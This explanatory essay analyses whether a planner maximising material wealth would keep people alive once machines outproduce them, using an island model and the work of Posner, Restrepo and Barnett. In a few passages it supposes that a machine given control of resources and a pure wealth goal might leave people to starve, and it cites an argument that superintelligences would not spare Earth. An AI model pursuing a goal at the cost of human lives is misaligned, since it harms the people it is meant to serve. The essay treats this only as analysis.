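# Would a planner who maximises material wealth keep people alive once machines are more productive?

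## The question and the ideas it needs

In economics, a planner is an imagined single decision-maker who allocates all of an economy's resources to one stated goal. Suppose the goal is to end up with as much material wealth as possible, and machines can do every kind of work that people do. Keeping people alive takes land, energy and equipment that the planner could use for other things. Would the planner keep feeding and housing them?

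One can work out what would follow if machines became more productive than people without believing that they ever will. Cunningham's *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay on the economics of advanced AI, takes this conditional approach. One can also work out what the goal of maximising wealth implies without believing that a real government or company would pursue nothing else.

### A planner with an island

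Suppose the economy is an island of 10,000 hectares that no ships visit, with a power station, a large stock of robots and 1,000 inhabitants. All the island's numbers are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic. Growing the inhabitants' food takes 200 hectares, and their houses, heating and medical care use some of the electricity and the robots' time. If the planner stopped growing food, the robots could use that land for solar panels and workshops and build more robots there. Each spring, the planner must decide whether to plant crops again.

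The planner places no value, positive or negative, on the islanders' survival in itself, so it will sow the fields only if doing so leaves the island richer in the end. Working out whether it does requires a few terms.

Material wealth (K) is the stock of goods and productive equipment, regardless of who uses it. The island's robots, solar panels and sacks of grain all count, and a house counts the same whether or not anyone lives in it. Economists also measure wealth in other ways, some of which would change the answer.

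Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a narrower and a broader meaning. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, uses the term for systems that match people at intellectual work, and separately assumes that robots will soon match them at physical work. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, and Cunningham include physical work in the definition. The planner's problem requires the broader meaning, in which machines, including robots, can do every task people do, such as teaching arithmetic, setting a broken arm and laying a water main. An island whose machines could design a water main but not lay one would still need a digging crew.

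Machines are still some way from being more productive than people at physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) found that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but compete with people on cost in only 0.3% of job tasks. In desk work, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best AI models met 65% of the criteria that the research institute Epoch AI applies to its own staff, too few for any of the tested tasks to pass without revision. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models, including newer ones, and none met the staff standard.

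The marginal product of a person's work (w) is the extra output the economy gets from adding one more worker. If the island produces 4 more units of goods a year with 1,001 people at work than with 1,000, the marginal product is 4 units. The last worker may add very little even in an economy that would collapse without workers. Korinek describes farming societies before the Industrial Revolution this way. Land was fixed and population grew, so each additional worker added less than the one before, until the additional worker produced just enough to stay alive. People did nearly all the work, yet, in his words, "the marginal human was dispensable". With industrialisation, equipment and technology multiplied much faster than people did, labour became the bottleneck, and its average return rose to about 20 times what a person needs to subsist. Whether the marginal product of work is low therefore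 depends on what else the economy has plenty of.

### What it costs to use a field for food

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. Korinek gives the example of a hundred million dollars that could go either to training the next AI system or to relieving hunger in Africa. Suppose that a hectare of the island yields 50 units a year when the robots use it. The opportunity cost to the planner of growing potatoes there is then 50 units a year, even if the seed and the digging take almost no resources.

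Barnett thinks such a contest over land could one day happen, though he grants that the scenario is speculative. The resources that make up farmland could generally be used to run computer hardware instead, so a large enough population of AGIs might push up the price of land until people's wages no longer covered their food.

The same contest also affects how much people can produce. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a farmer with no land, tractor or seeds, who is not very productive. If machines make better use of land and tractors than farmers do, a manager who wants output will give the land and tractors to the machines. The farmer's marginal product then drops, even though the farmer is as skilled and willing to work as before.

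Upkeep (s) is the value of the resources needed to keep one person alive for a year, measured by what those resources would produce in their best alternative use. An islander's food takes a fifth of a hectare, which could otherwise produce 10 units a year. Housing, heating and care use resources that could produce another 5, so upkeep is 15 units a year.

When upkeep is valued this way, better machines can make people more expensive to keep. If better robots raise the yield of a hectare from 50 units to 500, the planner gives up 100 units instead of 10 to feed one islander, though the islander eats the same amount as before. The share of the island's output that goes to people need not rise, since output has grown as well. Korinek raises the related possibility that, under AGI, computers, robots and human labour will become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food.

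Korinek expects such trade-offs to persist however rich the economy becomes, though some people expect AGI to end them by making goods abundant enough for everyone. Economists call a good scarce whenever its price is above zero, and that price reflects these trade-offs. Cunningham likewise expects fixed supplies of land, energy and minerals to limit growth eventually.

Abundance does make it easier to be generous. Keeping all 1,000 islanders takes 15,000 units a year, which is 3% of the 500,000 the island could produce if the robots had every hectare. A planner who cared about the islanders at all might well accept that, but the small share makes no difference to one who wants only wealth. On these figures, each islander adds 4 units a year and uses 15, which leaves the planner 11 units worse off.

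### Four claims to keep apart

Arguments about AGI and human work often slide between four claims:

- Machines produce more than people do.
- Human work is worth nothing.
- Wages fall below subsistence, so that a full-time worker cannot buy enough food and shelter to live.
- People end up without support.

They sound like stages of a single decline, but each needs an argument of its own.

Human work can still be worth something when machines are better at every task. Suppose that in an hour a robot can either weld ten frames or sort ten crates, while an islander can sort two crates and cannot weld at all. An islander who sorts two crates saves the robot twelve minutes, in which it can weld two more frames. Economists say that a person has a comparative advantage in a task when doing it means giving up less production elsewhere than it would for anyone else. The islander's work is worth something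 so long as robot time has another use and the islander does not get in the way or tie up tools that a robot needs.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar result in a formal model of an economy where computing power can do all economically valuable work. Wages in the model converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, much as the islander's hour is worth twelve minutes of a robot's time. They stay above zero but could be very low.

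Comparative advantage is a good reply to the claim that AGI will make human work worthless, but it does not address the claim that human work will pay too little to live on. Barnett argues at length that the principle shows both sides gain from trade, but is consistent with wages at any level, including one at which a worker cannot afford enough calories. Korinek makes the same objection with the example of horses, which had a comparative advantage over people and still have one, though the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value. Similarly, an islander who adds 4 units and needs 15 can have a comparative advantage without adding enough to cover their own needs.

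Yet people whose wages fall below subsistence are not necessarily destitute. A wage is only the price of a person's work, and their welfare, or how well they live, depends on everything they receive. Children and most retired people earn no wages now and live on support from their families, pensions, savings or the state. Barnett, who guesses there is about a one-in-three chance of wages below subsistence within 20 years, says he is not predicting starvation, because people could live on dividends, government support and charity. Korinek thinks a small share of the rapidly growing output could make up what workers lose, though he expects the politics to be hard.

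Wages and welfare can differ widely. If a market replaced the planner on the island, the islanders could have enough to live on even if their work were worth nothing. If they owned a tenth of the land and machines, they would receive 50,000 of the 500,000 units produced each year, more than three times their upkeep. If they owned nothing, a 3% tax on the machines' output would cover their upkeep, as would a gift of the same size from the owners.

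The conclusion that low wages would leave people without support therefore also requires a premise about who owns things and who is willing to give. That premise may turn out to be true. Barnett does not rule out that people could lose their property through expropriation or violent revolution. It would then matter a great deal that they could no longer earn a living, because wages are a fallback for people who own nothing and whom nobody chooses to help.

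### Why economists use a planner

On the island as first described, one planner controls everything. Nobody hires anybody, so there are no wages, and there is no property, tax or charity to support people in other ways. The equivalent of a wage below subsistence is a marginal product below upkeep, meaning that a person's work adds less than it takes to keep them alive. Whether people get fed depends on that comparison and on the planner's goal. In a market economy, an islander whose work adds 4 and whose upkeep is 15 could still live on rent from a field he owned, but here the planner controls all the land.

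Economists usually assume a planner who maximises the population's welfare, and compare the planner's choices with market outcomes. The method works just as well with a different goal, such as maximising material wealth. It is useful because it shows what a goal implies before anyone adds markets, ownership or politics. In a real country, people may stay fed because their work pays, because they own land and shares, because they vote, or because others care about them, and it is hard to observe how much each of these contributes. Economists can start with a planner model that includes none of them, then add them one at a time.

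The term "planner" can also be fairly literal. A state that controlled the whole economy and aimed only to increase its capital stock would face the same choice as on the island, and so would a machine that someone had given control of the resources and the same goal. Either could abandon the fields without being hostile to people.

The device leaves out a lot. Real economies have many owners with different aims, real decision-makers lack much of the knowledge they would need, and a thousand islanders would resist if robots dug up their potatoes. Some of these omitted facts may favour keeping people, which is a reason to examine them separately rather than build them into the starting point.

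The first step is therefore to define wealth, since a planner who counts services to people as part of the island's wealth is solving a different problem. The next is to compare one person's marginal product with their upkeep in a single year. The same problem can then be studied over many years, in which a planner who spends a unit on food also gives up all the machines it would have grown into. Once the planner's best course is known, we can look for reasons why someone who wants only wealth might still keep some people alive. It makes sense to change the problem only after that, by adding human welfare to the goal, setting a minimum that wealth cannot override, or giving people income through ownership and taxes. The last step is to ask what would keep that support in place once nobody needed people's work.

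## Choosing what counts as wealth

Whether the planner grows food for people depends first on how it measures wealth. Economists and legal scholars offer several measures, and each counts a meal differently.

The planner could count the island's stock of material wealth in a chosen year, the horizon (T). Under this measure, human consumption counts as a loss, because grain eaten in the third year is missing from the barn at the horizon. Feeding a person is worthwhile, like fuelling a tractor, only if the person adds more to the final stock than the food takes from it.

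Governments more often track yearly output. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services that an economy produces in a year, so a crate of potatoes adds as much to it as a machine part with the same price. A planner that wants high output this year has no reason to prefer making machine parts to producing food unless the prices differ. This changes over a longer period, because a new machine raises next year's output, while a potato does so only if the person who eats it works.

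GDP is also a poor guide to how people live. It does not depend on who gets the goods, so it is the same whether a thousand islanders share the harvest or one of them takes it all. It does not depend on what the goods are for either, so a hospital and a row of idle robots add the same amount if they have the same price. GDP also leaves out most of what people do for one another without payment. The legal scholar Richard Posner (1979), in *Utilitarianism, Economics, and Legal Theory*, gives the examples of bringing up children and a friendly game of bridge, which both have value. For the same reason he refused to equate wealth with gross national product, a measure similar to GDP, and wrote that a society does not become richer if women give up work in the home for prostitution.

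Posner proposed measuring wealth by what people are willing to pay for things. The planner's goal is then human consumption, but only by people who can pay. Feeding a person with no money is a cost, unless someone with money wants that person fed.

The planner could also add up everything that people consume over the years, giving later years less weight. At a discount rate of 3%, 103 units of food next year count as much as 100 units now. Under this measure, a robot matters only because it will later make something that people use. A meal counts equally whoever eats it, though economists often convert consumption into welfare so that a hungry person's meal counts for more.

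### Two plans for the island

Suppose the planner is choosing between two ten-year plans. Plan A keeps all 1,000 islanders alive, and plan B stops growing food at the start, so they die. As before, the islanders' upkeep takes 15,000 units a year, their work adds 4,000, and the robots could produce 500,000 if they had every hectare. Suppose also that whatever people don't consume becomes equipment that never wears out, and that each unit of new equipment raises output by a tenth of a unit in every later year. These figures are also illustrations.

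In the first year of plan B, the robots produce 500,000 units, all of it equipment. Under plan A, the islanders' work raises output to 504,000 units, but they consume 15,000, which leaves 489,000 for equipment. Plan A is therefore 11,000 units of equipment behind after a year. Over ten years the gap grows to about 175,000 units, more than ten times the first year's gap, because the missing machines would have helped to build others. If each islander's work had added 16 units a year instead of 4, plan A would have ended with more equipment as well as more people.

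Which plan has the higher GDP depends on the date. If food and care are priced at what their resources would otherwise have produced, people's consumption doesn't change GDP in the first year but their work adds to it, so GDP is 4,000 units higher under plan A. By the fifth year, the extra equipment under plan B produces more than the islanders' work did, so GDP is higher under plan B. A planner maximising GDP would therefore feed people if its target were this year's GDP, but not if its target were GDP ten years from now.

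Willingness to pay can't rank the plans until we know who has money. If nobody survives plan B, nobody would pay anything for the robots, so by this measure an island with nearly 8 million units of new equipment has no wealth. Suppose instead that one islander owns everything and eats under both plans. The other 999 have nothing to offer, so their wish to eat adds nothing to the sum. Plan B then ranks first unless the owner would give up about 175,000 units of final equipment to keep the others alive. The ranking could reverse if the 999 owned the potato fields. The planner would then have to ask what payment they would accept for the fields, and people who would starve without a field might refuse any price.

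| What the planner counts | Human consumption is | Plan A: people fed | Plan B: people not fed | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final stock (equipment added by year 10) | a cost | 7.79 million | 7.97 million | B |
| GDP in year 1 | neutral | 504,000 | 500,000 | A |
| GDP in year 10 | neutral that year, but past consumption has cost equipment | 1,168,000 | 1,179,000 | B |
| Willingness to pay, nobody survives plan B | the point, for those who can pay | above zero | 0 | A |
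| Willingness to pay, one owner survives both plans | the point, for the owner | depends on the owner | depends on the owner | B, unless the owner would pay enough to keep the others |
| Human consumption over ten years, discounted at 3% | the point | about 132,000 | 0 | A |

Both plans involve the same land and the same robots throughout. Saying that plan B makes the island richer conveys little unless you also name the measure of wealth.

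### Posner's wealth maximisation

Willingness to pay has been the most debated of these measures, because Posner thought judges should use it to decide cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law*, his 1973 book *Economic Analysis of Law* brought the subject to the attention of legal scholars generally, and his work had provoked a vigorous controversy by the late 1970s.

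In the 1979 article, Posner defines wealth as the value, in dollars or their equivalent, of everything in society. A thing's value is what people would pay for it or, if they already own it, the price they would ask for it. A preference counts only if it is backed by money. If someone buys a bag of oranges for $5, the bag was worth less than $5 to the seller and more than $5 to the buyer, so the sale makes both wealthier.

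If the second person had instead crushed the oranges by accident, there would be no sale and no price. A court would have to estimate the accident's expected cost to the owner and compare it with what the other person stood to gain from the activity that caused it. Posner thought courts could often make such estimates fairly accurately, though less accurately than a market. The island has no markets, so its planner would always be in the court's position and would have to estimate what everyone would pay for everything.

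Posner offered this as a better basis for ethics than utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right choice is the one that produces the most happiness. He argued that nobody had found a way to measure happiness, and that rights were insecure under utilitarianism because it would remove them whenever treating people like sheep would raise total happiness. He also thought a consistent utilitarian would have to approve of secretly killing a disagreeable grandfather if it made the family happier.

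In 1985 Posner tied his measure to consumption, defining a nation's wealth by the benefits its people get from what they consume. Unlike a planner that counts the final stock, one with this goal needs consumers, because a robot that makes nothing anyone would pay for adds nothing to wealth. But it counts each person's wishes only as far as that person can pay.

In *The Economics of Justice* (1981), in a chapter revised from his 1979 article, Posner spelled out what this meant for people who cannot support themselves. People who cannot earn enough for a minimum decent standard of living, he wrote, "are entitled to no say in the allocation of resources" unless they are "part of the utility function of someone who has wealth", which means that someone with money cares what happens to them. His example was a person born "feeble-minded" whose net social product is negative. Such a person would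 have no right to the means of support, even though they were not to blame for being unable to earn them. Posner granted that the result "grates on modern sensibilities" but saw no escape from it consistent with any of the major ethical systems. *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization*, Hammond's 1982 review of the book, quotes the passage at length.

The islanders, too, have a negative net social product. Posner had in mind an unfortunate few in a society where most people could earn a living. If machines did all the work better and more cheaply, almost everyone might fit that description, and only those who owned property, or whom an owner cared about, would count. Posner's measure does not require owners to work for their money, so an islander who inherited a field and never dug it would count for as much as the field could buy.

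Hammond thought wealth maximisation treated people much like sheep, which is awkward because Posner had criticised utilitarians on similar grounds. Posner held that the number of sheep to keep is determined by "the intersection of the marginal product and marginal cost of keeping sheep". Hammond concluded that the principle, taken to its logical end, requires unproductive people whom nobody will look after to be slaughtered or left to die, like old sheep that no longer give enough wool.

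Only part of this conclusion seems to follow. Posner relied on a system of rights to protect people from those who would gain by harming them, and Hammond himself accepts that under it nobody could kill the grandfather without paying him enough to agree. A penniless person who has a right to his own body could refuse to sell his life at any price. But he could not make a farmer feed him, since he owns none of the food and has nothing to offer for it. The theory therefore implies that he would be left to die, but not that he would be slaughtered. This distinction gives the islanders little protection, because the planner already controls all the fields and can leave one unsown without taking anything they own.

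Posner also rejected a well-known way of including such people. John Rawls and John Harsanyi had asked what rules people would choose in an "original position", without knowing who they would turn out to be. Someone who might be unable to work would presumably want rules that provided for people who can't. Posner objected to the method partly because it "opens the door to the claims of the nonproductive". He is stating that his theory leaves those claims out more than he is arguing against them.

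### Wealth that changes with its owner

Posner's measure depends on who owns what, so total wealth can change even when nobody has made or destroyed anything. Ng (2016), in *Posner's Wealth Maximization for Welfare Maximization*, shows this with an economy of two people and 100 units of each of two goods, here called food and cloth. One person thinks a unit of food is worth two units of cloth, and the other thinks a unit of cloth is worth two units of food. If the first person owns everything, the cloth is worth 50 units of food to him, and total wealth is 150 units of food. If the second person owns everything, the cloth is worth 200 units of food, and total wealth is 300. Transferring everything from the first person to the second would therefore appear to double the economy's wealth if the planner measured it in food, but halve it if the planner measured it in cloth.

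Hammond found a related flaw. Posner seems to have treated his principle as equivalent to the Kaldor-Hicks test, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do. Hammond points out that economists have known since 1941 that this test can rank one state of affairs both above and below another. The contradiction can arise when a change is large enough to shift prices and so alter what people can afford. Valuing everything from a fixed starting point would avoid it, but Hammond considered this impractical because after many changes nobody could say what people would have paid at the beginning.

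Posner thought critics exaggerated the problem. He thought that even a switch to strict liability for car accidents, which would make drivers pay for harm that was not their fault, would not change prices enough to prevent a comparison. Hammond replied that this was a factual question that Posner had answered without data. Ng is closer to Posner and thinks the measure is precise enough for most relatively small decisions in an economy of many millions of people.

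Ng's defence works for the rules on car accidents, but probably not for deciding whether to feed a whole population, which is about as large a decision as a planner can face. Under plan B, the demand for potatoes, bedrooms and doctors disappears along with the islanders, which changes the prices the planner would need to compare the two plans.

### Dworkin's objection and Posner's retreat

In *Is Wealth a Value?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1980) argued against maximising wealth as a goal in itself. He used Posner's measure, by which someone who pays $4 for a thing he would have paid $5 for becomes $1 wealthier. Dworkin describes a society as maximising its wealth when its resources are distributed so that the sum of all such individual valuations is as high as possible. He objected that wealth is worth having only for what can be done with it, so a larger sum that made nobody's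 life better and served no other purpose would be no improvement.

Suppose the one surviving owner in Plan B already has more robots than he can use, but would still pay a little for each additional one. The extra equipment then counts as extra wealth. To explain what good it does, we have to point to something besides the amount, such as the owner's safety or a better life for people who might come later. If it does no such good, it is hard to see why anyone should care that the total is higher, let alone why 999 people should go without food for it.

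Posner (1980), in *The Value of Wealth*, replied to two critics, Dworkin and Anthony Kronman. He argued that wealth maximisation explained many rules of the common law, the law that judges make case by case, and was also "an ethically attractive guide to social policy". The second claim does not fully answer the objection. A guide to policy is attractive because of its results, so anyone who defends wealth maximisation this way has to say which results make it attractive. Dworkin could agree that a richer society often has more of the things that matter.

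Another defence of wealth maximisation was that the people who lose under it have in a sense agreed to it. Ng finds that Posner did not adequately separate compensation that people receive in advance from purely hypothetical compensation. Someone who buys a lottery ticket accepts the risk of losing. But many people whom a rule makes worse off never accepted such a risk, and it does not help them that the winners could have compensated them. The islanders under plan B are an extreme case, because they lose everything and the planner never offers them anything.

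Posner later gave up much of the original claim. In Ng's account, from the mid-1980s he took a pragmatic position in which wealth is one consideration among several, and in 1985 he called wealth maximisation "an incomplete guide". He also proposed that courts could concentrate on wealth, because they have few good tools for changing how it is distributed, while legislatures handled distribution.

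Ng thinks the retreat left Posner without a way to weigh the considerations against each other. Ng proposes making welfare the ultimate goal and wealth a means to it, alongside a general policy of redistribution. Judges could then still use wealth maximisation as a working rule, but Ng thereby accepts Dworkin's point that wealth matters for the sake of something else.

### The measure in the strict version of the question

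The strict version of the question measures wealth as the stock of goods and machines at the end of the planning period. Under this measure, the planner's only possible reason to keep people alive is what they add to that stock. A planner that counts human consumption, or what people would pay, already has a reason to want at least some people around. If the planner used GDP, the answer would depend on the year it chose to measure.

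Dworkin's objection gives us a good reason not to want such a planner, but it does not change what the planner does, because a planner can pursue a pointless goal as consistently as a sensible one.

Measuring the final stock requires a fixed price list. Robots and sacks of grain can't be added together until someone decides how many sacks a robot is worth, and in an ordinary economy buyers decide that. If the planner's prices depended on what buyers were willing to pay, the value of a potato would collapse once nobody was left to eat it. So the planner has to keep to a list drawn up at the start. This may lead it to build some odd things. For example, if the list set a high price on houses and they took few resources to build, the planner could cover the island with houses that nobody lived in.

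Few people would say that they want wealth in this sense, but some institutions have reasons to act as if they did. A company's accounts record wages as an expense and a new machine as an asset, so a manager who wants the balance sheet to grow has some reason to prefer machines even when workers would produce the same amount. The managers of an endowment or a state investment fund may be in a similar position if their employers judge them by the fund's size, since every payment to its beneficiaries makes it smaller. Rewarding people for increasing a stock is tempting because its size is usually easier to measure than how well it serves its purpose.

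States have also traded food for equipment on a large scale. The Soviet government kept exporting grain during the famine of 1932–33, partly to pay for imported machinery. This shows how far a government that controls the harvest can go in trading food for equipment, although Soviet leaders also had military and political aims and did not want only a larger capital stock.

The island's planner has nobody to pay, whereas most institutions that accumulate wealth eventually have to pay some of it out. Shareholders want dividends, pensioners want pensions, and voters want hospitals, and each group has some power to insist.

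## Comparing what a person produces with what a person costs

Over a single year, a planner who counts only the final stock keeps a person if their marginal product, w, is at least as large as their upkeep, s. A person whose w exceeds s adds to the island's wealth. When s is larger, machines would have made more from the land, power and materials used to support that person.

When calculating w, the planner has to account for the tools a person uses. If someone digs ditches with an excavator, the planner credits them only with what they add beyond what a robot would have done with the same excavator.

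The planner applies the test to one person at a time. Each islander adds 4 units and uses 15, so all 1,000 fail. If ten of them had a rare skill and each added 20 units, the planner would keep those ten. In some kinds of work, each additional person adds less than the one before. The planner would then keep people up to the point where the last one's product just covered their upkeep, as in Posner's rule for sheep.

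### How better machines change the result

A person can pass the test one year and fail it later without becoming less productive. Suppose, in an example separate from the island, that a person's work adds 5 units of output a year and that feeding and housing them takes 2 units of land. At first, machines get 1 unit of output a year from each unit of land, so the person's upkeep is 2 units of forgone output, and the planner gains 3 by keeping them. Later, improved machines get 4 units from each unit of land. The person eats the same food and does the same work, but their upkeep is now 8, so the planner loses 3 by keeping them.

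| Machine yield per unit of land | Upkeep (s) | Person's product (w) | Planner's gain from keeping the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | −3 |

The person fails the test once the yield passes 2.5. At a yield of 4, they would have to produce 8 units or live on 1.25 units of land to pass again. Better machines might help with either. If engineers also found ways to feed and house someone on a quarter of the land, upkeep would stay at 2 and the person would still pass. Much depends on whether machines get better at supporting people as fast as they get better at other things.

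### The limit on a person's product

The example assumes that the person's product stays at 5. Restrepo's model gives a reason why something similar might happen. It divides the economy into many kinds of work, each of which either people or computing power ("compute") can do. Compute includes the energy that machines need for physical jobs. Restrepo assumes that every kind of work takes a finite amount of compute to replicate, however large, and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

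He then divides the list into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science, must keep increasing for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows. His examples include crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

In the long run, compute takes on all the bottleneck work. Suppose only people maintained the power lines. Their number would stay the same while the rest of the economy grew, and an extra hour of maintenance would become so valuable that it would be worth putting compute on the job, however much it took. People could still help with bottleneck work, and some supplementary work might still be done only by people.

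If we leave supplementary work aside, output then follows a simple formula:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Y is yearly output, Q is the amount of compute, H is the compute needed to do everything that people do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Before AGI, machines and people multiply each other's output, so a new machine makes the people who work with it more productive. This formula only adds their outputs together, so a person contributes A times the compute that their work saves, even if Q doubles.

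Suppose, for example, that each unit of compute produces 2 units of output, and that 100 people can each do the work of 3 units of compute. Each person adds 6 units of output. With 1,000 units of compute, the economy produces 2,600, of which people contribute 600, or 23%. With a million units of compute, it produces about 2 million, and people still contribute 600, or 0.03%. In Restrepo's competitive economy, wages equal these contributions, so labour's share of income falls towards zero while wages stay the same.

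He puts a human brain at roughly 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and the world's computers at about 10^21, the equivalent of a thousand to a hundred thousand brains. He cites an estimate that the total could eventually reach 10^54. All the human brains now alive would then perform less than a trillionth of a trillionth of those operations.

Supplementary work pays less than the compute needed to replace it would produce elsewhere. If a potter earned more than that, it would be profitable to replace her, so only potters who earn less keep their jobs.

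Many of these jobs would disappear under the planner. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that his measure of output combines what the economy makes with how much consumers value it, which is why feeding and sheltering people can appear among his examples of bottleneck work. A planner who wants a large stock of machines has no consumers to please and little use for hotels or live music, so the work most likely to stay human in Restrepo's economy mostly adds nothing to the planner's total.

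The model leaves out upkeep, but we can add it. Suppose the resources that keep one person alive could instead support some extra compute. The person's product is at most A times the compute they replace, and their upkeep is A times the compute they displace. A cancels, so their product can cover their upkeep only if they replace at least as much compute as they displace.

Some improvements in technology don't weaken the planner's case for keeping people alive. In an extension of the model, AI also does scientific research, and its discoveries make every unit of compute and every hour of human work more productive. This raises w and s in the same proportion, so the result doesn't change. But if engineers fitted four times as much compute onto the same land, upkeep would quadruple and the person's product would stay the same, as in the table.

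The change could be gradual or sudden. Restrepo describes two paths. On the first, the algorithms exist but compute is scarce, so machines take over tasks slowly and wages move smoothly. On the second, compute is plentiful, and people keep their jobs only because nobody has worked out how to automate the work. When someone automates the last task that a group of workers can do, their wage drops at once to the value of the compute needed to do that work. An islander with a scarce skill might therefore produce much more than they cost one spring and less than they cost the next.

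### A zone without AGI

However, Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before, even though compute limits what anyone can earn.

Suppose that before the robots arrived, the 1,000 islanders produced 20,000 units a year. If a tenth of the people can produce a tenth of the old output, a typical group of 100 working with the old methods in a zone without AGI would make 2,000 units. If the same group would add only 1,500 in the economy with robots, moving it into the zone would raise total output by 500, so an economy that already maximises output would have moved it. In such an economy, the group must therefore add at least 2,000 units wherever it works. The same reasoning applies to every typical group, and so to the whole workforce, though workers with particular skills can still lose.

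If this held on the island, the planner would have little reason to stop feeding people. The islanders supported themselves before there were any robots, and they could do so again in a corner of the island without reducing what the robots produce.

But a zone for people takes up land. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument assumes compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production also needs another scarce resource, people in the zone have to compete for it with the AGI economy, and the proof no longer works. With the old methods, 100 islanders would need a tenth of the island, or 1,000 hectares, to make their 2,000 units. Robots could make 50,000 units on the same land.

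Restrepo thinks the scope for harm is still limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if it didn't, the combined income from labour, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and people own those resources as well as their labour. On the island, though, the planner controls the land, so the extra income goes into the stock.

Thompson and colleagues set a stricter condition, that in an economy with scarce materials, space and energy, AI would have to be able to replace those as well as labour to produce Restrepo's results. They also consider the gains to workers "much less assured" because the proof starts from an economy with no compute, whereas ours is already partly automated. The proof therefore does not show whether workers would gain relative to today.

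The economist Seth Benzell raised much the same problem in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast he and Fradkin made about the paper. He compared the zone to the old idea that anyone can go into the forest and cut wood, and objected that a very powerful AI might need the wood first. He still gave a 70% chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and raised it to 71% after discussing the paper. AGI alone does not imply low wages, and one can take the problem of scarce resources seriously while expecting wages to rise.

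### What comparative advantage leaves out

Even if the zone fails, comparative advantage keeps a person's product above zero. The islander who sorts crates would save a robot twelve minutes for each hour worked, or 400 hours over a 2,000-hour working year.

Suppose the land and electricity that keep this islander alive could instead build and run one more robot for 6,000 hours a year. By keeping the islander, the planner gains 400 robot hours and gives up 6,000. The planner would still be right to have the islander sort crates rather than do something else, for as long as the islander is there.

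The theory of comparative advantage comes from trade between countries, where it makes sense to take both countries as given. England can buy wine from Portugal, but it can't turn Portugal's food into more English workers. A planner who controls everything can convert what sustains one side into more of the other. *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an exchange about AI and jobs, gives the examples of reprogramming a farm robot to clear land for a chip factory and using the materials that maintain houses to build more robots.

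*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* illustrates this with the European arrival in the Americas. Europeans could have traded with the people who lived there, to the benefit of both. But the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily more profitable to the Europeans than their land, so the potential gains from trade did not protect the inhabitants from people who could take that land.

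In *On comparative advantage and AGI*, Charles Dillon illustrates how little comparative advantage guarantees by noting that about a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet today.

The economist Noah Smith makes one of the better-known cases for well-paid human work after AGI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He argues that comparative advantage will preserve good jobs, provided that something limits the total amount of AI without limiting people. The limit could be a shortage of compute or restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use. In the one-year test, such restrictions work partly by lowering s. If the planner may not put machines on a field, it gives up very little by planting potatoes there. The strict version of the planner faces no such restrictions.

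### Barnett's forecast

Barnett guesses that there is a one-in-three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100 years. His argument, like the objection to Restrepo's proof, depends on some resources being in fixed supply.

He starts from a standard formula for output. With land included, it is

Y = A × L^a × E^b × N^c

L is labour, E is equipment, N is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents are positive and add up to 1. If AGIs can do everything that workers do, building more of them increases L. Each worker, human or artificial, then has less equipment and land to work with, and so adds less to output.

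In the near term, wages could fall sharply if AGIs multiplied much faster than equipment such as railways and factories. Barnett points out that the world's supply of compute routinely doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous undertaking. But AGIs could also build factories and invent better methods, and he thinks it plausible that this would keep wages up for many years.

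He does not expect it to last, because innovation must slow down at some point. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, the fixed supply of land and energy would push wages down, as it did before the Industrial Revolution. Wages could not stay below subsistence for long then, because workers starved and the survivors became scarcer. If AGIs do the same work, their number doesn't fall when people cannot afford food, so wages could fall to the cost of running a machine.

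To illustrate the effect on the planner's test, suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for equipment and 0.1 for land, and that labour and equipment both grow a thousandfold while technology and the amount of land stay the same. The marginal product of a worker halves, while the marginal product of a hectare rises about 500 times. A worker who used to produce 500 times the value of the land that fed them now produces half that value, and nearly all of the change comes from the price of land.

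In this formula, better technology does nothing to prevent that. A rise in A multiplies a worker's product and a hectare's product equally, so the ratio between them depends only on the exponents and the amount of land per worker. This result comes partly from the formula, which economists use because it is simple. A real economy might find more ways to do without land. Better farming would also help if it let people live on less land.

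### Replies to Barnett

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, disputes Barnett's counting of AGIs as additional workers. That would be accurate only if an AI could replace the same number of people in every job. If it can replace 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, it is an imperfect substitute, and people can specialise in the work where its lead is smallest. Tabarrok notes that even college graduates are not perfect substitutes for people without degrees. He also expects new technology and more equipment to make people more productive, and owners of AI to spend much of their new income on things people make.

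The last of these would not help anyone on the island, since the planner buys nothing for its own enjoyment. The other two could raise w. But Tabarrok is discussing wages, whereas the planner's test also includes upkeep. A technology that doubles what a person produces does not keep them alive if it triples what machines can produce with their field. He acknowledges that his argument is "not a mathematical deduction", and that abundance could lower the price of what people make by more than their productivity rises.

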